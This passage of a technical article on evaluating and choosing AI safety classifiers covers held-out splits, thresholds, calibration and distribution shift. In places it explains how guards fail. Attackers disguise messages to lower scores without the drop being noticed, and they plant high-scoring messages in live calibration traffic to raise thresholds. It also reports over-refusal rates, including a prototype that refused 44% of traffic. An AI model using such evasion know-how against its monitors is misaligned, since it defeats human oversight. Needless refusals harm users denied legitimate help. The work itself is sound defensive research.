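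Two other features of the study make the gap look smaller than it is. About 10.5% of the samples, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in other datasets, so holding out a dataset did not remove all its text from training. For some models, Fomin also chose which layer to read by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, which slightly inflates the lower figures.

Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor that may benefit if customers distrust existing benchmarks, but he has released his code and the datasets are public. He tested probes rather than fine-tuned safety classifiers. His attacks were also fixed in advance, and he acknowledges that the study therefore doesn't cover attackers who adapt to a particular probe.

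*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports results from two ways of splitting data from nine public sources. With a random split, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 2B missed 3% of attacks. When trained on four sources and tested on the other five, it missed 33%. For a classifier that needs less computing power, which combined decision trees based on word frequencies, the miss rate rose from 4% to 74%.

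The main measure, F1, is hard to interpret because 97% of the samples from the five held-out sources were malicious. A classifier that flagged everything would score 0.985, while Gemma scored 0.795. The held-out sources also contained many plain harmful requests, while the training sources contained more elaborate jailbreaks, so the test changed the type of attack as well as the source.

When Majhi and colleagues instead trained Gemma on the random mix of all nine sources and tested it on the same five, its F1 was 0.997, but many of the test examples had presumably been in its training data. Their best result, an F1 of 0.981 for a small model called Mamba, may have the same problem, because they used a single version of Mamba for every test and its training data probably included examples from all nine sources.

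Not every grouped test shows a drop. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four families of attacks that try to extract a system's hidden instructions. Its detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the held-out family, with no false positives. All four families have the same narrow aim, so a detector trained on three may learn most of what it needs to catch the fourth. But the paper split the harmless prompts at random, so a detector could score just as well by recognising their source.

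*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another evaluation that holds out whole datasets, removes duplicates between them and uses the same threshold throughout. This design also tests whether a threshold chosen on familiar data gives a similar false-positive rate on the held-out datasets.

### Testing on new red-teamers

Cunningham and colleagues split the data by author for the static tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. None of the red-teamers who produced the roughly 7,000 test exchanges had contributed to the training data, so a classifier could not score well by recognising the habits of someone whose writing it was trained on.

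Splitting the data by author does not guarantee that the test examples use new attack methods. The red-teamers all sought information about the same group of weapons, and those in the test set may have used techniques that the people who wrote the training examples also knew. A stricter test would hold out both the author and the attack family.

We also can't judge how precise the results are from the number of exchanges alone. If 35 people had written 200 exchanges each and ρ were 0.3, the 7,000 exchanges would carry as much information as about 115 independent ones. At the probe's miss rate of about 1.4%, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for independent exchanges. Comparisons between classifiers would be more precise than this suggests, because all the classifiers were tested on exchanges by the same people.

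A grouped result can also be too pessimistic, since some future attackers will copy attacks that are already in the training data. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attacks in a random split and 30% when the developer holds out attack families. If half of next month's attacks belong to familiar families, the overall miss rate will be about 17.5%. Reporting both figures lets readers see how much the overall miss rate depends on the share of attacks from familiar families.

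### Training on earlier rounds and testing on the next

A split by round trains on everything collected up to some date and tests on what came next. Unlike the other groupings, it follows the order in which a deployed classifier meets its data. People, methods and instructions may all change between rounds, so the test captures their combined effect. (Piet and colleagues tested their detector by date in much the same way.)

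In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), an early study with repeated rounds, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues started with a classifier trained to recognise offensive comments on Wikipedia. They asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. They collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier with them and repeated the process twice. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

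Dinan and colleagues also split each round into training, validation and test sets. The table shows the percentage F1 for offensive messages on each round's test set.

| Training rounds, in addition to Wikipedia | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The first retrained classifier scored 71.8 on test messages from round 1. It scored zero on round 2, but only because the researchers had kept just the messages that got past it. The next classifier scored zero on round 3 for the same reason. The classifier with less training data appears better on round 3, at 32.1, because the researchers hadn't selected those messages for getting past it. A round collected against one classifier is therefore an unfair basis for comparing that classifier with others.

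A test is more informative if it includes failed attempts. Of all the messages workers submitted, the latest classifier marked 74% as safe in round 1, 32% in round 2 and 19% in round 3. These figures are closer to a miss rate on new attacks, though the workers had two tries for each point and could learn from the first. A developer who wants to test by round should keep every attempt and the classifier's decision on it.

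Even then, each round gives only one observation of how much attacks change, and the next change may be a different kind. After round 3, Dinan and colleagues let the workers reply within a conversation, where a harmless-looking sentence can be offensive because of what came before it. The workers' average score against the improved classifier rose from 1.6 to 2.9 out of 5. The classifier had become better at judging single messages, but the three earlier rounds had tested it only on those.

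## Setting the threshold when harm is rare

After choosing a classifier, the developer still has to set its threshold. This is model selection too, because each threshold gives a classifier with different error rates. Legitimate users send nearly all the traffic, so developers usually start by deciding what share of harmless messages the system may flag. They then find the threshold that meets this limit on a sample of harmless messages and accept whatever miss rate results.

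### Keeping false positives below a limit

Minimising one error rate while keeping the other below a limit, α, is called Neyman-Pearson classification. A threshold that meets the limit on a sample may not meet it on new messages. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and, in each, chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the negative cases. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%, and choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better.

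Their remedy uses n harmless messages that played no part in training. The developer sorts their scores and uses the k-th lowest as the threshold. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless messages exceed. The threshold is too low only if at least k of the n scores lie below q, and each score does so with probability 1 − α. The chance of breaking the limit is therefore at most

C(n, k)(1 − α)^k α^(n−k) + C(n, k+1)(1 − α)^(k+1) α^(n−k−1) + … + (1 − α)^n,

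where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from n. The developer picks the lowest k for which this sum is below a chosen risk, such as 5%. The rule works for any classifier that gives scores.

Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that, in general, a conformal prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. When a threshold is set using n harmless messages, exchangeability makes a new harmless message's score equally likely to take any rank among the old scores. If the threshold is the old score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, the chance of flagging the new message is at most α. But this chance is an average over possible calibration samples, and the threshold from one sample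 can flag harmless messages at a rate above α.

The table compares the rules for the 400 harmless validation exchanges in the running example and a limit of 1%.

| Rule | Validation exchanges flagged | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at most 1% of the sample | 4 | 63% |
| Conformal | 3 | 43% |
| Neyman-Pearson, with a 5% risk | 0 | 2% |

Setting the threshold at the highest harmless score in the sample is the safest way to limit false positives, but it lets more attacks through. With fewer than 299 harmless exchanges, even that threshold carries more than a 5% risk that the true false-positive rate exceeds 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, keeping the risk to 5% requires at least 2,995 harmless exchanges.

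The developer should take these 400 exchanges from a fresh sample, because neither guarantee holds if they were also used to pick the winner from 50 candidates.

### Counting rare false positives

If the classifier flags none of the 400 harmless exchanges, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or about 0.75%. At a million messages a day, the system could still flag about 7,500 harmless ones.

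Measuring a low false-positive rate takes far more data than ruling out a high one. The relative standard error of a low rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so a relative error of 20% requires about 25 false positives. If the true rate is 0.1%, the developer needs about 25,000 harmless exchanges to see that many. Halving the rate doubles the number of exchanges needed, and halving the relative error quadruples it. As with red-teamers, a sample that comes largely from a few heavy users carries less information than one of the same size spread across many users.

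### When one message in 10,000 is harmful

Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among a million messages, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. If one message in 100,000 were harmful, only about 1% of its flags would be correct, even with the same miss and false-positive rates.

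A stricter threshold makes flags more reliable but misses more attacks. The next table uses the single classifier from the earlier example on combining classifiers, where attacks score four standard deviations above harmless messages on average.

| False-positive rate | Miss rate | Harmful messages caught per million | Harmless messages flagged per million | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
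| 0.1% | 18% | 82 | 1,000 | 7.6% |
| 0.01% | 39% | 61 | 100 | 38% |

The best row depends on what the system does with a flag. Withholding one reply from a legitimate user is a nuisance, but in the first two rows, closing an account after a single flag would mostly punish innocent people.

The first threshold can be much looser if a flag only triggers a second check. In an earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of their internal red-team examples, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. They reversed the usual approach by limiting misses at that stage and accepting the resulting false positives. The later production system had an escalation rate of about 5.5%. At that rate, if one message in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than one in 500 escalated exchanges is harmful.

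### Refusal rates at Anthropic

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* used one threshold for prompts and another for replies. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of the two and chose the one that caught the most attacks in their test collection while meeting three limits. Refusals could rise above the unguarded model's rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. The false-positive rate on single-turn WildChat queries could be at most 5%.

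On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. According to Anthropic's announcement, the rise was not statistically significant, but the classifiers may still have caused extra refusals. The study's error bars treat each refusal rate as a separate binomial estimate. If the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations, a 95% interval calculated this way would run from about −0.05 to 0.81 points, which excludes a rise of a full point but not a rise of twice the reported size.

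The true rise in refusals is unlikely to be zero, because a classifier that only blocks messages cannot make a system refuse less. If both systems were scored on the same replies, all 19 conversations are extra refusals. A paired calculation on the same data then gives an interval of about 0.23 to 0.59 points, which excludes zero.

Average refusal rates also hide large differences between users. The classifiers, which screened for chemical-weapons content, blocked an additional 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry-related WildChat conversations. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models, and 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. Suppose a classifier flags 3.4% of harmless chemistry messages and 0.05% of other harmless messages. If chemistry grows from 1% of traffic to 10%, perhaps because a university signs up, the overall false-positive rate rises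 from 0.08% to 0.39%.

An earlier prototype in the same study refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, while an improved version refused 1.74%. Red-teamers attacked the prototype, so their results apply to a system that few customers would have tolerated.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) reports a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the production system scored live traffic without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate was probably a little lower.

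Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a reduction of almost seven-eighths. But the 2025 figure is imprecise and comes from a system with different rules and thresholds. They also measured their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Compared with that rate, the reduction is about a third.

The production figures also show that a threshold set on public data can carry over poorly. The older design and a newer one that reads prompts and replies together both had thresholds set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. In production, the older design refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%. The two designs were therefore not compared at equal refusal rates in production, and the older one had the advantage of flagging about twice as much.

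### One error rate is much easier to monitor

A developer can check the false-positive rate every day without labelling any messages. Because nearly all messages are harmless, the share of messages flagged is a close upper estimate of that rate. For example, if 100 of a million messages are harmful and the developer sets the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 0.1%, at least 900 of the 1,000 flagged messages are harmless. The false-positive rate is therefore between about 0.09% and 0.1%.

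The developer has no such shortcut for measuring the miss rate. At a miss rate of 5%, a million messages contain five missed attacks among nearly 999,000 unflagged messages. To estimate that rate with a relative standard error of 20%, the developer would need about 475 harmful messages. People would have to read 4.75 million randomly sampled messages to find that many, and even careful readers would probably overlook some disguised attacks. Reading only messages that scored just below the threshold takes less work, but it misses attacks that score far below it.

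Developers therefore estimate the miss rate on red-team data. In principle, they could apply the Neyman-Pearson rule with the classes reversed. Tong and colleagues calculate that 59 examples are enough to keep an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires the examples to be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. A developer can come close to this for harmless messages by sampling recent traffic, but nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks, because attackers can change what they send.

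### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose the classifier from the last table has its threshold set for 0.1% false positives. If harmless messages change so that their scores rise by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to 0.48%. At a million messages a day, the developer would see daily flags jump from about 1,100 to about 4,900 and could respond within hours.

If attackers instead find a disguise that lowers their scores by one standard deviation, the miss rate rises from 18% to 54%. The false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, and the classifier produces about 35 fewer flags a day. That drop is roughly the size of random daily variation, so the developer would probably not notice it.

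Several studies from 2026 found that thresholds do not transfer well even between collections of harmless data. *Beyond AUROC* uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on different harmless traffic. According to the paper, the curated prompts developers often calibrate on can differ substantially from what chatbot users write.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested text-similarity guardrails for AI agents, with thresholds set to produce no alerts on 192 harmless calibration cases for either of two models. On 192 new harmless cases with different request templates and source formats, the guardrails flagged 7.8% of replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. Zero alerts in 192 calibration cases implies an upper limit of about 1.5% on the false-alarm rate for similar cases, so bad luck in calibration cannot explain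 these results. The stricter threshold also reduced detections for the first model from 11 of 19 real problems to one. Because templates and formats changed together, the experiment does not show which mattered.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested probes on models that process both images and text. Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on one data set produced rates as high as 79% on another. Resetting the threshold on the new data's harmless examples met the target in every configuration, but this required labels, and the paper checked the result on the same examples it used to reset the threshold.

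A threshold can also become wrong when a developer updates the main model, because a probe reads that model's activations and its scores can change even when the messages stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) resets the threshold after an update by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model. A second method uses unlabelled traffic to set a new threshold that flags the same share of messages as the old one, such as the top 0.1%.

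Resetting a threshold on live traffic means an attacker can raise it by adding high-scoring messages to the calibration data. If the threshold is set to flag at most 0.1% of 25,000 messages, it depends on only the 25 or so highest scores. A stored set of prompts is harder to tamper with but becomes outdated.

### Conformal guarantees under shift

*ConformalGuard* (2026) applies a conformal limit on false positives to email filtering. A classifier calibrated to a 1% limit on legitimate emails from the company Enron had a measured false positive rate of 2.1% on legitimate emails from another collection. The guarantee did not apply because it requires the calibration and test emails to be exchangeable, and these were not. Monitoring can alert a developer to such a change but, according to the paper, cannot restore the guarantee under arbitrary shift.

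Some extensions of the method weaken the requirement. If only the mix of inputs changes and the developer knows how much more common each kind has become, reweighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) covers the case where the developer doesn't know the new mix in advance. Its method trains a second classifier to judge which group an input belongs to, and its guarantees depend on how accurate that classifier's probabilities are. It may be reasonable to assume they are accurate for harmless traffic, but reweighting still cannot account for new attack methods.

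A conformal limit on false positives remains valid when only the attacks change, because it concerns harmless messages alone. It could therefore hold even if the classifier missed every new attack. *ConformalGuard* states that it guarantees neither recall nor robustness to attackers.

### When scores are read as probabilities

Some developers treat the score as the probability that a message is harmful and choose a threshold such as 0.5, or one based on how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. This works only if the score is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of messages with a score of 0.9 are harmful.

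Calibration depends on how common harm is. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on data that are half harmful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one message in 10,000 is harmful, the odds have to be multiplied by 1/9,999, which leaves a probability of about 0.09%. A message would need a score of 0.9999 to be as likely harmful as not. (This assumes that harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before and only their proportions change.)

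Scores also become unreliable when the form of the input changes. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, measured this with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For a small version of Qwen Guard, the error was between 2 and 9 percentage points on eight tests with ordinary prompts and replies. It was 49 points on records of AI agents using tools, and 41 and 40 points on two benchmarks in which the input includes a policy to apply. Every public guard model they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one of these three benchmarks. (An older study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), had found that under jailbreak attacks, guard models were generally worse calibrated on prompts than on replies.)

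To reduce the error, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and presented each in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record. They retrained the small model to treat the forms alike and penalised it for being more confident about one form than its performance on the others justified. The average calibration error on the three unfamiliar benchmarks fell to 8 points, compared with 30 without the penalty. Temperature scaling, a standard fix that divides the model's raw scores by a constant, reduced it only to 18.

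Better calibration is useful when confidence decides which cases go to a human reviewer. With the penalty, the retrained model could handle 73% to 78% of cases itself, compared with 34% to 42% without it. But temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a developer who flags the top 0.1% of traffic would catch the same attacks with or without it.

The model's F1 score on the agent records was 10% before retraining and 66% after. Because F1 is measured at a single threshold, these scores don't show how much of the original failure came from a badly placed threshold and how much from ranking harmful records below harmless ones. Resetting the threshold on harmless agent records could fix only the first problem. Pham and colleagues tested new formats and policies. They did not test entirely new kinds of harm, and they do not claim that the improvement extends to them.

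## Choosing a classifier for attacks not yet seen

The developer in the running example has to choose one of 50 candidates before next month's attacks arrive. Error on old attacks can be a poor forecast of error on new ones and still lead to the right choice. Suppose candidates A, B and C miss 3%, 5% and 8% of old attacks, so the developer chooses A. If they miss 23%, 25% and 28% of new attacks, the developer badly underestimated the error, but A was still the right choice. If they miss 40%, 25% and 15%, the developer should have chosen C.

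Which candidate is best depends only on how the classifiers rank by error, though the level of error matters for other decisions, such as whether to deploy a classifier at all. Attackers can change the ranking by responding to the deployed classifier, but it can also change when nobody has adapted to any of the candidates.

### Candidates that tie on old data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained copies of one image classifier from different random starting points. The copies' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on some kinds of corrupted images.

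For example, suppose every attack in the old data combines a familiar role-play opening with a harmful request, and harmless messages contain neither. A probe adds w₁ to a message's score if it contains the opening and w₂ if it contains the request, then flags scores above 0.5. Every probe with w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives the old attacks a score of 1 and harmless messages a score of 0, so all these probes have the same validation error.

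If a new attack drops the opening, its score is w₂ alone. A probe with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 misses it, while one with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 catches it. More validation data of the same kind would not separate the two probes, because no old message contains one cue without the other. (A penalty on squared weights would favour 0.5 for each, which puts the new attack exactly on the threshold.)

The developer can break such ties with messages that separate the cues, such as harmless role-play and plainly stated harmful requests. Holding out attack families can also reveal differences. For example, Fomin's probes on four language models scored almost the same in cross-validation but differed clearly on held-out datasets.

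### When the ranking carries over

Validation error still has some use despite underspecification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many image classifiers on familiar and shifted test data. For most shifts, classifiers that were more accurate on the familiar images were also more accurate on the shifted ones. The relationship was nearly linear once the researchers rescaled both accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function.

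Suppose a shift lowers every classifier by one unit on that scale. A classifier that catches 97% of old attacks falls from 1.88 to 0.88 and catches 81% of new ones. One that catches 95% falls from 1.64 to 0.64 and catches 74%. Both old figures are far too high as estimates for new attacks, but the ranking stays the same, and the gap between the classifiers grows from two percentage points to seven.

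This is most useful for comparing classifiers of very different quality. Among 50 candidates whose validation errors differ by only a point or two, the scatter around the line can easily be larger than the differences the line predicts. The findings of D'Amour and Miller are therefore compatible.

Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations, for example when classifiers detected tumours in tissue images from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2022) found real data on which the correlation was negative. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of their choice of models.

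### When better validation accuracy means a worse classifier

A ranking of classifiers can reverse on new data when accuracy on old data comes from a shortcut. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard example, Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits dyed red or green. The colour matches the label for 90% of the images in one group, 80% in another and only 10% in a third. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that reads only the shape of the digit can be right at most 75% of the time.

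Suppose the developer trains and validates on the first two groups. A classifier that uses the colour is right about 85% of the time there, and one that uses the shape is right 75% of the time. Because the colour shortcut gives a lower validation error, the developer picks that classifier, which is then right on only 10% of the third group. Holding out either training group for validation would not help, because the colour predicts the label well in both.

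A safety classifier could fail in the same way if nearly all the role-play in its old data were harmful. It could score well on that data by flagging role-play, then do badly once harmless role-play became popular and attackers switched to other disguises. Wrong labels make this more likely because they limit how well a classifier can score by recognising harm itself. Sanyal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

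The ranking is therefore more likely to hold when new attacks are harder versions of old ones, and more likely to reverse when they break a pattern that the top-ranked classifiers rely on. The developer may not know which kind of attack to expect.

Li and colleagues propose choosing models on a balanced validation set. They train a network to extract features that distinguish the training domains, such as colour, then pair each validation example with one that has similar features but the opposite label. When they also balanced the training data this way, their classifier was right on 69.7% of the group with the reversed colours. The method needs examples with both labels for each pattern. If the old data contain no harmless role-play, the developer has to collect some to pair with role-play attacks.

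### Three rules for choosing a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that choosing a model's settings is a learning problem, which requires an assumption about how new data relate to old. They compared three selection rules on seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time, trained models with 20 random combinations of settings on the others, and repeated the whole study three times. The table's last column gives the average accuracy on the held-out domains for ordinary training, which minimises average error.

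| Rule | What the developer maximises | Assumption | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | Accuracy on held-out examples from all the training domains together | The new domain resembles the training domains | 67.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Average accuracy on training domains held out in turn, before retraining on all of them | Old and new domains come from one population of domains | 63.8% |
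| Oracle | Accuracy on labelled examples from the new domain | Such examples are already available | 68.9% |

In the running example, the developer can do pooled validation by splitting the exchanges at random, or leave-one-domain-out validation by holding out each attack family in turn. The oracle would require a labelled sample of next month's attacks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid way to compare methods, but it indicates how much a better selection rule might help.

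Pooled validation beat leave-one-domain-out by 3.2 percentage points, even though holding out domains might seem closer to deployment. Most of the difference came from the coloured digits, where accuracy was 52.0% with pooled validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out. On the other six collections, the average difference was only 0.8 points. Even the oracle, which chooses using labels from the new domain, was only 1.2 points more accurate than pooled validation on those six.

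Leave-one-domain-out has two weaknesses that could explain this. It scores models trained on fewer domains than the final model, and those models may need different settings. It also averages over only a few domains, so a developer with 4,000 attacks from five families gets only five observations of how well a candidate handles an unfamiliar family. Also, nobody knows whether next month's attackers will draw their methods from the same population as last month's.

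### A rule frozen before the test

Zaveri tried to combine the strengths of pooled validation and leave-one-domain-out. For each new domain, he considered 64 configurations of an image classifier, with different settings such as the learning rate. He kept the 16 with the best pooled validation accuracy, measured the accuracy of each on training domains held out in turn, and picked the one whose average accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains was highest. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises configurations that do well on some domains and badly on others.

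He designed the rule on two image collections, then tested it without changes on two others. The 14 new target domains were four wildlife-camera locations and the interiors of ten car models.

The rule's average gain over pooled validation was close to zero (0.097 percentage points, 95% interval −0.685 to 0.960). It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with the largest gain being 2.7 points at one camera location and the largest loss 4.3 points for one car model. The interval includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm, so the study does not show that the two rules are equally good.

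As Zaveri intended, the rule found a configuration in all 14 cases that scored higher than the pooled winner on the training domains, measured by average accuracy minus standard deviation. Only five of those configurations were also better than the pooled winner on the new domain.

The results also depended on chance in the final training run. When he trained the chosen configurations from five random starting points, which of the two rules did better depended on the starting point in 11 of the 14 domains. He later compared nine variants of the rule with pooled validation on all four collections, and none of the variants met his criteria for further testing.

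A selection rule that ranks candidates well overall may not pick the best one, because it can reliably reject bad candidates and still put the top few in the wrong order. In the development data, Zaveri had measured all 64 configurations on every target domain. Pooled validation accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with target accuracy, yet the configuration it ranked first was 0.9 points less accurate than the best one.

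His only text experiment, an earlier one, classified product reviews as positive or negative. It used a different rule, which weighted the average and the worst accuracy on held-out product categories equally. Under one of his two search methods, the rule lowered accuracy on new categories by 0.34 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.65) and did worse in nine of ten repetitions.

These figures probably don't apply to text safety. Each image domain contains examples of every class, whereas an attack family contains only harmful messages, so a developer has to decide which harmless messages to test alongside it. Zaveri gave equal weight to errors on every class, while a safety classifier has to work at a very low false-positive rate. And none of his new domains came from people trying to avoid detection.

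Holding out attack families gives a more realistic estimate of a classifier's error on unseen attacks than a random split does, but that alone is no reason to expect developers to choose a better classifier. A developer who wants to use held-out families for selection can test the selection rule as Zaveri did, on families that weren't used to design it.

### Reweighting old attacks

If the developer knows how the mix of messages will change, importance weighting can correct the validation error for each candidate. Let p_old(x) and p_new(x) be the probabilities of message x in the old and new data. The method averages the loss over old messages after multiplying each by

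w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Weighting each old message by w(x) works because p_old(x) × w(x) = p_new(x), so each kind of message counts in proportion to how often it will occur in the new data. The correct label for a given message must stay the same, an assumption known as covariate shift.

In the earlier example, where role-play rises from 10% of attacks to 50%, each old role-play attack gets a weight of 5 and every other attack a weight of 0.56. The weighted miss rate is 11%, as before. Another candidate that misses 5% of both groups does worse on the old mix (5% compared with 3.8%) but better on the new one (5% compared with 11%).

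Large weights make the estimate less precise. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of unweighted examples is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this formula, the 400 attacks in this example are equivalent to about 144 unweighted ones. If only four of the 400 were role-play attacks and half of next month's will be, they are equivalent to about 16.

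An attack method with no counterpart in the old data has p_old(x) = 0, so its weight would be infinite, and there is no old example to apply it to. Suppose 30% of next month's attacks use such a method and the classifier misses all of them, along with 5% of the rest. The true miss rate is 33.5%, but reweighting the old attacks can only recover the 5% miss rate on the rest. Xu and Tibshirani (2022) note in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* that reweighting already works poorly when old and new data overlap only a little, especially when the inputs have many dimensions.

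The developer also has to estimate the weights, usually by training a second classifier to tell old messages from new unlabelled ones. But if one message in 10,000 is harmful, the weights will mostly reflect how harmless traffic has changed.

Xu and Tibshirani propose an alternative that needs the new inputs but not their labels. They fit a model, use it to generate artificial labels for both old and new inputs, refit the model to the artificial labels on the old inputs, and count its errors on the new ones. When the inputs shifted in their simulations, this estimate tracked the true error much better than cross-validation did. However, the method relies on the fitted model to generate realistic labels. If a classifier mistakes a new attack for a harmless message, most of the artificial labels for that attack will also be "harmless", and the estimated error will be too low.

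### What a general bound can promise

Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on the new error in 2010, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier h of a given type,

e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + D + λ,

where e_old and e_new are the error rates on old and new data. D is the largest difference between the old and new data in how often any two classifiers of that type disagree. λ is the smallest total of old and new error that a single classifier of that type can achieve.

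The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. On new messages, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so e_new(h) is at most e_new(h*) plus the rate at which they disagree. That rate is at most D higher than on old messages. On old messages, the two can disagree only if one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most e_old(h) + e_old(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

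The developer can estimate e_old(h) from held-out data. Estimating D requires new messages but no labels. Estimating λ requires labels for the new messages too, and λ may be large if the definition of harm has changed or if a disguise makes harmful messages look exactly like harmless ones. Both D and λ are unknown before next month's attacks arrive.

The bound doesn't help the developer choose between candidates of the same type either. D and λ are the same for all of them, so the candidate with the lowest old error always has the lowest bound. If D + λ is 40%, candidates with old errors of 3% and 5% have bounds of 43% and 45%, but their new errors could be 40% and 10%.

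In *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) study models that first convert each input into an internal representation. The difference between old and new data depends on this representation, so it varies between candidate models. The researchers prove that, for a fixed final classifier, limiting error on the old data more strictly can never reduce the smallest achievable difference and may increase it. The model with the lowest validation error may therefore be a poor choice for new data.

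Their selection rule gives 80% of the weight to classification loss and 20% to a measure of how much the training domains differ inside the model. They can't measure the difference from an unseen domain. The rule chose better models than pooled validation for seven of 12 training methods on one image collection and for eight on another. But averaged over the 12 methods, accuracy was about 0.4 percentage points lower than with pooled validation on the first collection and about 0.5 points higher on the second. On the group of coloured digits with reversed colours, average accuracy rose only from 10% to 11%.

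### Estimating errors without labels

Developers may have new messages that privacy rules or promises to customers prevent anyone from reading. For such cases, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a second model to predict whether a guard model's verdict on a message is correct. The second model learns from labelled public data and then judges verdicts on unlabelled messages. The paper tests the method on three open guard models with 13 datasets, holding out each dataset in turn. The guard models' average accuracy was 58%, 68% and 69%.

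The best second model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with written instructions and ten labelled examples. It judged between 79% and 84% of the verdicts correctly, depending on the guard model. Because there are only two possible verdicts, rejecting one means choosing the other, so the developer could have replaced the guard model's verdicts using GPT-5.4's judgements and got the same accuracy. The improvement may mainly show that GPT-5.4 is a better classifier than the smaller models. GPT-5.4 may also have seen some of the public datasets during training.

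Smaller second models estimated the probability that each guard model's verdict was correct. With the best second model for each guard model, a developer could accept the 24% to 36% of verdicts rated most likely to be correct, with an error rate of at most 10% among them. The rest could go to a slower, more accurate check.

The same probabilities are much less useful for choosing a classifier. Their average calibration error was at least 20 percentage points for every combination of models, and Faulkner and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates of accuracy in production. An error of that size can hide a difference of a few points between two candidates, unless it is nearly the same for both. Some second models also made the same mistakes on held-out datasets, so their agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

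### Ten guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a request as academic research or ordinary business. The table shows the nine models for which the paper lists results on both sets, along with their errors on harmless prompts from the two sets combined.

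| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12.0% |
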